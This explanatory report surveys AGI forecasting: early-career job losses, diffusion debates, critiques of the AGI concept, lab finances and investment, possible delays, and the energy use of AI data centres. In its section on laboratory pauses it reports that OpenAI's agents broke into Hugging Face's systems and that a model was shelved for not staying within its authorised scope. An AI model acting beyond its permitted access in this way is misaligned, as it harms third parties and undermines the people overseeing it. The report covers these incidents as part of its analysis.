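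The best evidence that some people are already losing jobs to AI concerns workers at the start of their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford use payroll records to follow employment by age and occupation. In their August 2026 update, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, compared with 13% in their first paper a year earlier. They found no widespread displacement of workers overall.

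Other researchers have found no effects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. In 2025 they reported no detectable change in either, and ruled out an average effect of more than about 2%. The same year, the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations in the United States had not changed unusually fast since the release of ChatGPT.

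These results conflict less than they seem to. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 1% of workers, a 19% shortfall among them would lower total employment by about 0.2%, which is too small for any study of the whole labour market to detect. A survey of people with jobs also reveals little about graduates who weren't hired.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. At about the time ChatGPT appeared in 2022, interest rates rose sharply and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared workers within the same firms, which should remove the effect of any shock that hit a whole firm equally. It would not remove the effect of firms cutting back on trainees first, as they often do in lean years. But the gap widened in 2026, long after the initial shock, which makes AI a more plausible explanation.

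### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

A sufficiently capable AI system might redesign an office itself, which electricity could not do for a factory. *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* quotes an interview in which Dwarkesh Patel describes to Nadella how this might happen. Patel imagines a model that learns on the job as people do. Its developer places copies in every occupation, and whatever one copy learns becomes available to all the others. A firm could then adopt AI much as it hires a new employee, without first rebuilding its procedures.

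Narayanan and Kapoor are extremely sceptical of such "drop-in replacements". They say the actual obstacles in many trades are rules and conflicts of interest, which a better model does not remove. Both sides could be right about different obstacles. Suppose a hospital needs five years to adopt a system, three for technical work and staff training and two for approvals and negotiations with insurers. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast and leaves the second unchanged, adoption takes 2.3 years, which is less than half the original time but far from immediate.

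New firms might shorten the transition further. A company that starts with AI has no existing processes to reorganise, and if it can undercut its rivals, they will have to adapt or close. New firms can enter advertising more easily than hospital care or air traffic control, where they need a licence.

Patel's argument also depends on continual learning, which the models of late 2026 still lack. Until they have it, someone has to tell each copy how the firm works. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects to take decades, not months or years.

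Some critics accept that AI has spread slowly but deny that this makes it normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since effects may be gradual only at first. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for systems that could, within a few decades, replace people in much of what they do. The dispute is partly about the title, since Narayanan and Kapoor do expect profound change and have said that they would have preferred to call their essay "AI as Technology" if readers would have understood the contrast.

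The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, identifies a more substantial disagreement, about whether AI will come to do everything that people can do, and do it better. If it does, theahura thinks it is almost a tautology that no jobs will be left. But some jobs could remain, because people might still prefer a human nurse or judge, and while computing power is scarce, it could be more profitable to use AI for the most valuable work and employ people for the rest. Even so, such AI would prevent workers from responding to automation as they usually do, by moving to tasks that nobody has automated yet. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on workers being able to do this when they call humans "a moving target".

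### Harm does not wait for diffusion

A technology can cause a disaster before it has spread widely enough to raise national productivity. One group with access to one model could attack a power grid or design a pathogen. The speed limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe mainly slow down customers who want to use AI lawfully and profitably, because criminals can ignore requirements such as approval from a hospital's ethics board.

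The developer itself faces few of these limits. It can use a new model in its own research on the day training ends, without finding a customer or waiting for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if AI could keep improving itself, some effects might arrive abruptly and their whole thesis would be more likely to be wrong. They want early warning systems for this possibility, though in September 2025 they judged that the field was nowhere near such self-improvement. METR's estimate in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is stronger evidence against that judgement than anything in the employment figures.

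One argument is that the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so a better design does not overcome them. This is persuasive for the economy as a whole, but less reassuring for a single laboratory, where the people who set the limits are also in a hurry.

Whether AGI is an event that someone can act on therefore depends on who they are. A supermarket chain can wait for a working product, but a government responsible for computer security has to act sooner. Yet even the government would do better to watch for specific abilities, such as breaking into well-defended networks, than for AGI. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a system could meet a definition of AGI without being able to improve itself, or improve itself without meeting the definition.

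### What present figures cannot decide

Whether AI transforms the economy over decades or suddenly in 2030, its effects in 2026 should be small. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in 2026. One economist might expect this contribution to rise by 0.1 points every year, while another might expect it to double every year.

| Year | Steady rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
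| 2026 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2027 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2028 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 2029 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2031 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

The two economists' forecasts are identical for the first two years, and in the third they differ by less than statisticians commonly revise such figures. By 2031 the gap is large enough to show that one of them is wrong. McKinsey's flat profits and the modest rise in software releases count against anyone who predicted large gains by now, but they don't show which economist is right.

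New models don't settle the question either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view, because their view is about what happens afterward. This is consistent, but it leaves them with few predictions that could fail soon. Two are that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Both concern the limits of AI's ability, so neither tests how fast AI spreads.

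A better measure would be how long firms in one trade take to get more finished work out of each new ability, such as reviewing a contract or testing a program. If this delay stays at several years from one ability to the next, that would support the comparison with electricity. If it shrinks to months as AI takes over the installation and training, that would support Patel's account, even if national statistics still show little change.

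### Whose values set the target?

The argument so far has treated AGI as a definite thing that may or may not have rapid effects. Other critics question the concept itself. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that some writers treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) give the fullest critique of the concept in *Unsocial Intelligence*. They start from the idea of a *thick concept*, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone "healthy", for example, describes their body and also judges its condition to be good.

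They argue that intelligence is a thick concept, because to call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it. Anyone who defines or measures intelligence has to decide what to count, and facts alone cannot settle that. Defining AGI raises the same problem and a further one, since AGI is also a technology that somebody thinks is worth building. They conclude that definitions of AGI contain political and ethical choices, which a small group of technical experts now makes and often presents as technical.

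Some of these choices are easy to spot. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, so it gives little weight to a parent's care for a baby at home. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine must turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. DeepMind's levels leave out physical tasks, and no reason is given, although physical tasks are no harder to test than mental ones.

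Blili-Hamelin and colleagues identify a subtler choice, which is to test one system against one person, even though people solve many problems together and can't solve some of them alone. They cite a study of groups that managed village forests in India and Nepal. Women gathered most of the wood and knew the forests best, but many groups allowed only one member per household, usually a man, and met when women were busy at home. This harmed both the women and the forests. A more intelligent leader would have helped little, because the groups lacked knowledge that only the excluded women had, as well as the women's consent to the rules.

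On this view, which goes back to the philosopher John Dewey, democracy is a kind of intelligence. It lets people bring conflicts into the open, try out solutions and object when these fail. A machine that finds the best means to a fixed end leaves out the hardest part, which is agreeing on the end. The paper therefore proposes giving the public a say in what AI researchers aim for, for example through citizens' assemblies. It argues that openness about definitions would probably not be enough, because most people lack the expertise to work out the alternatives.

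Much of this critique is right, and the paper states that containing values is not a flaw. But the critique weakens forecasts less than it may seem to, because although values determine which threshold a forecaster chooses, whether a machine has passed it is a question of fact. The critique is most useful as a warning against treating a date for one threshold as the date when machines will provide everything people value in human intelligence.

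### Is AGI a myth?

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at the Georgia Institute of Technology, goes further and calls AGI a myth. He attributes the myth to three fallacies, about generality, autonomy and power. His main target is the belief that AGI threatens human survival, so his argument may not all apply to predictions of AGI.

Mueller argues that machines are intelligent only in relation to particular tasks, so an unlimited, all-purpose intelligence makes no sense. It is true that no machine or person could be good at every conceivable task. But AGI, as the term is usually used, only has to cover the range of things that people do. That range is wide and not sharply defined, but it is finite, and a machine could cover it with one mechanism or many separate ones.

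The supposed fallacy about autonomy is the belief that machines will develop their own desires, such as a wish to survive. Mueller holds that machines pursue goals that people give them, and that apparent disobedience comes from faulty or conflicting instructions, which people can correct. Forecasters can accept this argument because none of the definitions used in forecasts requires a machine to have desires. But a system without desires can still do damage by pursuing a badly worded goal, and people can correct its instructions only if they notice the problem in time.

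Finally, Mueller objects to the assumption that superior reasoning brings unlimited physical power. A computer could not take over the world without electricity, factories and people or robots to maintain them. This argument closely resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power, and it is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence leads directly to domination. But it does not show that a capable machine would remain powerless, since companies may give it access to money, networks and laboratories for profit. It also does not address when such a machine will exist.

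A forecaster who wants to avoid most of these objections can use "all tasks at expert level" as the target. The word "all" removes the need to decide which work is valuable. Including tasks that teams perform answers the complaint about testing systems alone. The forecaster can also exclude roles in which being human is part of the job, such as serving on a jury or representing a town in parliament, as the AI Impacts surveys do. People would still disagree about some cases, such as what makes someone an expert parent or an expert judge. But the target is coherent, because a machine that met the standard under every serious answer would clearly qualify, while one that could not load a dishwasher would not.

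Under this definition, AGI is also a very late milestone. A machine that did everything except nursing and plumbing would not count as AGI, although it might already have transformed most offices. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large effects of AI to come well before it matches people at everything, and the uneven abilities of present models suggest that they are right. The clearest definition of AGI is therefore the least useful for warning of these effects, and anyone planning for jobs or safety needs forecasts of narrower abilities that will arrive sooner.

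## How do money, labour and politics speed or slow the pursuit of AGI?

However someone defines AGI, its arrival date depends partly on how much people spend on building it, and they spend more when they expect it soon. Investors give money to a laboratory they think is close to AGI, and the laboratory buys compute, which helps it train a more capable model. People who try that model predict an earlier date, which attracts more money.

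The loop can also run in reverse, as it did for OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. Its sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report. A later model, GPT-6.2, had a mixed reception, and by the end of November annualised revenue was nearly 20% below the company's internal forecast. OpenAI recently cut the size of a funding round and the valuation it sought, though investors still valued it at $1.25 trillion.

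### Who pays for the compute

A few technology companies own much of the compute, which they use themselves or rent to the laboratories. The latest plans of four of them total $720 billion to $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion. The total is nearly three times that of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These are the companies' own forecasts and include some spending unrelated to AI, but the four had already spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

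Until recently, such firms could pay for their data centres out of what they earned. According to a Reuters analysis of the same four companies and Oracle, reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), their operations brought in $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but their capital spending came to $556.9 billion. A year earlier they had $143.5 billion left over. Alphabet, Google's parent, now plans to sell securities worth $85 billion and Meta $95 billion, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Companies that need to raise money can't ignore investors' doubts for as long as those that spend their own profits.

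The laboratories' own finances are harder to compare, because only Anthropic has published detailed accounts.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss | Status of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | – | Filed with the US financial regulator |
| Anthropic, January–September 2026 | $33.2 billion | – | Filed, but part-year accounts are normally unaudited |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $0.6 billion (operating) | As above |
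| OpenAI, 2025 | $13 billion | $21 billion (spending less revenue) | Press report |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion (operating) | Press reports of an investor presentation, unaudited |
| OpenAI, end of November 2026 | $50 billion, annualised | – | Unnamed sources, unaudited |

*Anthropic vs OpenAI* (Financial Express, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue figures, and *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives third-quarter losses for Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's 2025 figures come from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

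OpenAI calculates annualised revenue by adding its active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, so the figure exceeds actual sales while the company is growing. The company has not earned $50 billion in a year, and its third-quarter revenue of $10 billion corresponds to only $40 billion a year. A report in September put the annualised figure near $70 billion, but Reuters reported in October that OpenAI hoped to reach that level by the end of the year. Anthropic records the full value of certain sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales.

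OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to buy far more compute than their present revenue could pay for. OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Over four years, that averages nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its annualised revenue. Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of long-term purchases and leases, about half of it due by 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). The laboratories can honour these contracts only if their sales keep growing very fast or investors keep covering the shortfall.

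Some investors in AI laboratories also supply them. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft and four chip companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares, and Anthropic has large contracts with several of them. If a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a laboratory that spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $1 billion although no outside customer has bought anything. Customer spending is better evidence of demand. Anthropic collected $26.3 billion in usage fees in nine months, but those customers were paying for what Claude can do now, not for AGI.

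### When a forecast becomes a plan

*Reflexivity* is the tendency of a forecast to change the outcome it predicts. Moore's law is a famous example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The industry began to plan around this rate. A company that made chip-making machines could design one for the chips due in four years, trusting that its customers would need it by then. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's remark that the law became "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they did not keep up with it.

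AGI forecasts could work in a similar way. Suppose AGI needs 64 times the compute of today's largest training run. If confident investors fund a fourfold increase in compute every year, a laboratory reaches that amount in three years. If doubtful investors fund only a doubling every year, it takes six. But if AGI also needs a discovery that will take ten years regardless of spending, investors' confidence makes no difference, and AGI is ten years away in both cases.

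Moore's law was also easier to check than progress toward AGI. Engineers could count the components on a chip, and customers paid for each new generation. Investors in AGI have no agreed measure of how close it is, so they could fund a mistaken approach for years before they found out.

A forecast can also help prevent what it predicts. If people take a prediction of dangerous AI by 2028 seriously, governments might restrict AI or laboratories might slow down, and dangerous AI would not arrive by that date. The prediction would then look wrong because people had acted on it.

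### Is the spending evidence that AGI is near?

Investment in AI of over $700 billion a year looks like a forecast by people who will lose money if they are wrong. Sarma and colleagues put the figure at more than $300 billion a year and contrast it with the AI boom of the 1980s, when the most ambitious single project received about $500 million over a decade.

Spending on AGI does not independently confirm the forecasts, because the firms that invest most are often the ones that predict AGI soonest. If a company's leaders expect AGI by 2029 and build data centres for that reason, the forecast and the data centres should count as one piece of evidence. Sarma and colleagues make it easier to count them twice, because they rate capital investment a highly robust signal on a scale that is supposed to reflect independence.

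Fear of a rival could also justify the spending. The directors of a company worth $3 trillion might think it would lose everything if a competitor reached AGI first. Spending $150 billion to prevent this would be worthwhile if they put the chance above 5%. Directors who thought AGI very unlikely might therefore spend as much as directors who were sure of it. They also know they can rent out data centres if AGI never arrives. Revenue from Microsoft's cloud service Azure grew by 48% in the third quarter, and the company still could not meet demand, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

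Companies have ordered equipment and begun construction, so we can be fairly confident that the laboratories will have much more computing power in 2027. The spending is weaker evidence about whether they will develop AGI.

### The argument that AGI predictions serve the powerful

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that such an abstract and absolute goal takes priority over everything else. People who expect AGI to solve climate change, for example, can justify the emissions of data centres, as Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt has done. The institute thinks that the constant promise of AGI keeps investment flowing and makes the technology appear inevitable, which gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI systems that already affect their citizens. It also holds that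 talk of AGI shifts authority over hospitals and schools from the nurses and parents who know them to technical experts.

Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that AGI is a vague term that helps technology executives obtain private and public money while avoiding accountability. Their examples include Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed that year.

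The evidence for these claims is uneven. The companies presented Stargate as a private investment, so it is better evidence of political support than of subsidy. The Senate removed the ban on state regulation by 99 votes to 1, which suggests that the promise of AGI had limited influence on legislators. Good Jobs First, which tracks subsidies, reported in 2025 that at least ten US states were each giving up more than $100 million a year in revenue through tax breaks for data centres. But several states introduced these tax breaks long before politicians talked about AGI, usually to attract jobs and construction.

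The argument about concentrated power is stronger. Anthropic's seven founders jointly own one share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to use it. Four people can therefore decide most shareholder votes at a company that sought a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion when it listed.

People with an interest in a forecast can still be right, but readers can compare their forecasts with those of people who have less to gain. University researchers and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly have no large stake in an early date for AGI, and their typical dates, in the 2040s and 2050s, are much later than those of laboratory heads. Self-interest could explain the difference, but so could the laboratories' better knowledge of their newest models.

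Self-interest does not explain well why forecasts have moved earlier. AI researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Metaculus forecasters have moved theirs even further since 2020. However, both groups are only partly independent of the laboratories, because they learn much of what they know from the laboratories' announcements.

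The AI Now Institute cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is a good argument against an executive's claim that more data centres will be enough, but researchers who think new ideas are necessary may still expect someone to find them soon.

The institute also argues that warnings about AGI help the industry by making its products seem all-powerful. This may be true when a company gives up nothing by issuing a warning, but the argument is less convincing when the company delays a product, as OpenAI did in the autumn of 2026.

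The political argument holds even if AGI arrives early. If it arrived in 2029, it would matter even more that four people could control one of the companies that built it.

### The people who train the models

Turning a language model into a useful assistant takes human labour as well as compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), by Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, describes the method behind ChatGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests for the model to imitate, and then to rank several of the model's answers to the same request from best to worst. They trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions to adjust the first. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

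Pay for such work varies widely. Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* in January 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. The text included descriptions of child abuse and torture, and several workers said the job had harmed them mentally. OpenAI had agreed to pay their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour.

Varsha Bansal reported in the *Guardian* in September 2025 that Americans who rated answers for Google's Gemini through the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour, or $21 with specialist knowledge. One rater's time limit for each task soon fell from 30 minutes to 15. Raters also described checking answers on medical subjects they knew little about. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other professionals to train models, said in October 2025 that it paid more than $85 an hour on average. These figures come from journalists and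 one employer, and nobody publishes regular statistics for the whole industry.

Wages are unlikely to delay AGI. Mercor said it was paying its contractors about $1.5 million a day, or $550 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of what the four largest technology firms plan to spend in 2026. Models are also doing more of this work themselves. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms, probably including other laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers.

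Poor working conditions for the people who rate models' answers could matter more than the cost of their labour. A rater with 15 minutes to check a medical answer may reward one that merely sounds right, and the model then learns to give more answers like it. The work that models still do badly, such as choosing a good experiment, is also the hardest to rate, because even experts may not know for months whether the choice was good.

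### What could delay AGI?

The estimates below are rough judgements of how much each obstacle would delay the first AGI system. They assume that compute is the main limit on progress. If AGI depends mainly on new ideas instead, most of these delays would matter less.

| Obstacle | Likely delay | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Shortage of memory chips | Two to five months | Moderate for 2027, weak after that |
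| Slow grid connections | Two to three months | Weak |
| Freeze in capital spending | Four to five months by the end of 2027, ten by the end of 2028 | Moderate if there is a freeze |
| Financial crash | Years | Weak |
| Local opposition | Weeks to a few months | Weak |
| Laws already passed | Weeks at most | Fairly firm |
| Enforced international limit | Years | Weak |
| The laboratories' pauses in 2026 | Weeks | Fairly firm |

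Adding the delays together can overstate their effect, because they can overlap. A data centre that is waiting for electricity does not need its memory chips yet, so if both arrive six months late, the data centre might open only six months late.

AI processors need large amounts of fast memory, and demand for memory chips has exceeded supply. The shortage was already raising costs in July for Apple, which has spent relatively little on AI, according to 金融界's *科技巨头AI投资狂潮 总投入突破1万亿美元* (2026). Meta gave higher component prices as a reason for raising its budget, according to IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), so part of the growth in spending buys no extra compute. If higher component prices made a data centre 20% more expensive, the same money would buy 17% less. A company whose budget grows by 60% a year would make up the difference in just under five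 months. A laboratory that quadruples its largest training run every year would lose less than two months. The delay would be longer if factories could not supply the chips at any price, because a new memory factory takes two years or more to build.

A data centre takes two or three years to build, but a new transmission line in a rich country can take four to eight, according to *Energy and AI* (2025) by the International Energy Agency. The agency estimated that a fifth of planned data-centre projects were at risk of delay. If a fifth of one year's new capacity arrived late, the industry would end that year about ten weeks behind schedule. Developers can avoid part of the wait by generating electricity on site with gas turbines, but the turbines also have long waiting lists.

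Texas, one of the main states for new data centres, has paused approvals for them. Because construction takes a long time, the pause should have little effect on the compute available in 2027 if it exempts sites already approved, but it could reduce the compute available in 2028 and 2029. A short pause would delay the affected projects by some months. If it lasted a year or other states copied it, the estimate in the table would be too low.

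Investors are already uneasy. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports that in November, 52% of fund managers surveyed by Bank of America expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Bank of America also estimated that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 60% more than in 2026, though the estimate may cover more than four companies.

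If companies planned to raise spending by 60% in 2027 and again in 2028, but instead kept it at the 2026 level, by the end of 2027 they would have built only what they had planned to build by mid-August, a delay of four to five months. The delay would grow each year the freeze lasted, reaching ten months by the end of 2028.

A crash would be much worse, because the laboratories depend on outside money. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If it can spend all of that, it could cover about three years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, but not the compute it has promised to buy. If a laboratory failed, others could use its data centres and most of its knowledge, so even a crash might delay AGI by a few years rather than decades.

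Local residents object to data centres because of their noise, water use and effect on electricity bills. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents had helped to block or delay in about three months of 2025. But that total includes the full value of projects that would take years to build, and a developer who loses in one county can often go to another. Opposition would have a greater effect if it became state policy.

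**Regulation.** No American or European law now caps the compute a laboratory may use or requires official permission to train a model. In July 2026, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's law on the most advanced models takes effect in January 2027 and mainly requires safety plans and incident reports. Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. American export rules stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, which may hold back Chinese laboratories, but the date of the first AGI depends on the fastest laboratory anywhere. A limit that the United States and China both enforced could delay AGI for as long as it lasted, but the two governments have so far agreed only to talk.

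**Pauses by the laboratories.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

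These pauses cost OpenAI perhaps one or two months, since GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by November. They probably delay the first AGI by less than that, because Anthropic's progress sped up in the same year. A laboratory that stops alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and it will no longer pause unless it has a significant lead. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman agreed. Neither has said how long the slowdown should last.

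## What does the pursuit of AGI cost in energy, water and materials?

Nobody knows how much electricity the pursuit of AGI uses, because the published figures cover all data centres or all AI. The International Energy Agency (IEA), whose totals are the most widely used, estimates that the world's data centres consumed about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025, roughly 1.5% of all electricity. (One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours.) The IEA's central projection for 2030, in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), is 945 to 950 TWh, or about 3% of global electricity demand. The agency's four scenarios for 2035 range from about 940 to 1,640 TWh.

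These totals also include email, bank records and video streaming. In *Is our embrace of AI naïve*, an opinion article in Physics World, Hansson writes that AI already uses 5% of American electricity. But the IEA's figure for all American data centres in 2025, 224 TWh, is about 5% of the country's electricity, so he seems to have attributed all data centre consumption to AI.

### Where to draw the boundary

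The IEA separately counts "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of servers with specialised AI chips. Their electricity consumption grew by 50% in 2025, and the agency expects it to more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030, which implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025. This is a closer measure of the energy used to pursue AGI, but it doesn't isolate that energy, because the same chips can be used to select advertisements or recommend videos.

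The IEA notes that none of the companies that publish energy figures per query has said how it divides its capacity. Counting by company is also awkward, because one company may own a site that another uses. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user.

Someone who wants a number therefore has to choose a boundary. The table gives a rough scale for three of them.

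| What to count | Rough electricity use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier training runs only | 2.3 TWh for one run that fills a 946 MW site for 100 days | Omits experiments, failed runs and everyday use |
| All work of the frontier laboratories | 25 TWh a year if the three largest AI sites run at full load, before cooling | Includes products that customers would want anyway |
| All AI-driven construction | About 150 TWh in 2025 | Includes AI that has nothing to do with AGI |

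The first two figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but the largest figure in the table is more than sixty times the smallest.

Counting only training runs is useful for comparing models, but it understates the resources used to pursue AGI, because no laboratory trains a leading model without many experiments, and sales of earlier models help pay for the work. The widest boundary suits electricity grid planners, who have to meet demand whatever the servers are doing. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 announced campuses of over 100 MW each, but announcements are a poor guide to consumption. In Texas, large users, most of them data centres, have asked for more than 230 GW of grid connections, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW.

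The middle boundary comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "the pursuit of AGI", because several of these laboratories name AGI as their goal. But they also sell programming tools and chatbots, and the same electricity serves both purposes. Measurement cannot determine how much to attribute to each, so we have to choose a rule, just as a sheep farmer might divide feed between wool and meat according to their prices. Ideally we would compare the present world with one in which nobody was trying to build AGI, but companies would still have built some of these data centres, and we cannot observe how many.

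### How people calculate a footprint

A company can calculate the energy used per request by metering the servers that answer its users and dividing their energy use by the number of requests, as Google did for its Gemini app. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, as much as nine seconds of television, and 0.26 millilitres of water. OpenAI gives 0.34 watt-hours for the average ChatGPT query. Google's figure excludes training, images and video. According to the IEA, video generation and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text request.

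A median does not reflect such requests. If 99 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each and one video uses 500 times as much, the median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the mean is about 1.4.

Ten billion queries a day would use only 3.65 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres consume, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour per query. The IEA made this calculation and concluded that companies must want most of their planned capacity for other uses, such as training, video or agents. Figures per query are therefore a poor guide to the resources used in pursuing AGI.

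Researchers estimate the energy used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the power each one draws and the hours it runs. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025) gives a peak of 1.7 kW per chip, including cooling, for Meta's model Llama 3.1, which trained on 16,000 chips. Together the chips would draw about 27 MW, and if the run lasted 80 days at this rate, it used about 0.05 TWh. Outsiders usually have to guess at least one of the inputs, and the estimate omits all the runs before the final one.

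Life-cycle assessment adds the emissions from making the equipment and, in a full study, from disposing of it. An assessment of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, attributed about 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide to its training. Half came from the electricity the chips used during training, 29% from the data centre's idle consumption, such as cooling and networks, and 22% from manufacturing the chips. These shares do not carry over to other models, because BLOOM's training in France ran mostly on nuclear power. On a grid with eight times the emissions per kilowatt-hour, manufacturing the same chips would account for about 3%.

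The French company Mistral published a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 in July 2025. Training and 18 months of use accounted for 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and 281,000 cubic metres of water. Mistral did not report training and use separately, although that distinction matters most here. It estimated that a page-long answer used 45 millilitres of water, more than 170 times Google's figure for a median prompt. The models and the lengths of the answers differ, but much of the gap is probably because Google counted the water its data centres used for cooling, whereas Mistral also counted water used further up the supply chain.

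The IEA calculates its sector totals by multiplying server shipments by estimates of how much power the servers draw and how heavily they are used. This method doesn't depend on what companies disclose about their models, but shipment records don't show what a server does after delivery.

### One large site for one year

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing equipment at Colossus 2, another SpaceXAI site, at about 946 MW. A year has 8,760 hours, so at full load the equipment would use

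946 MW × 8,760 h ≈ 8.3 million MWh = 8.3 TWh

or 1.7% of the world's data-centre consumption in 2025. This calculation has two faults, which pull in opposite directions. It leaves out cooling, although the world total includes it. Where Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that a site's total power at peak is 1.4 times that of its computing equipment, or 1.2 times for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. The calculation also assumes that the servers never slow down. A study of large cloud companies' sites found that they used 75% of their grid-connected capacity on average over a year, and the IEA's model has a world average of 48%.

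| Average load | Total power relative to computing equipment | Electricity per year | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 (no cooling) | 8.3 TWh | 1.7% |
| 100% | 1.4 | 11.6 TWh | 2.4% |
| 75% | 1.4 | 8.7 TWh | 1.8% |
| 75% | 1.2 | 7.5 TWh | 1.5% |
| 48% | 1.4 | 5.6 TWh | 1.1% |

A site full of scarce AI chips probably runs closer to 75% than to the world average, which includes many underused company server rooms. If so, the two faults roughly cancel, and the simple figure of 8.3 TWh is about right. It is still uncertain. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth only about 80% of the time, and that factor alone gives a range of 6 to 12 TWh.

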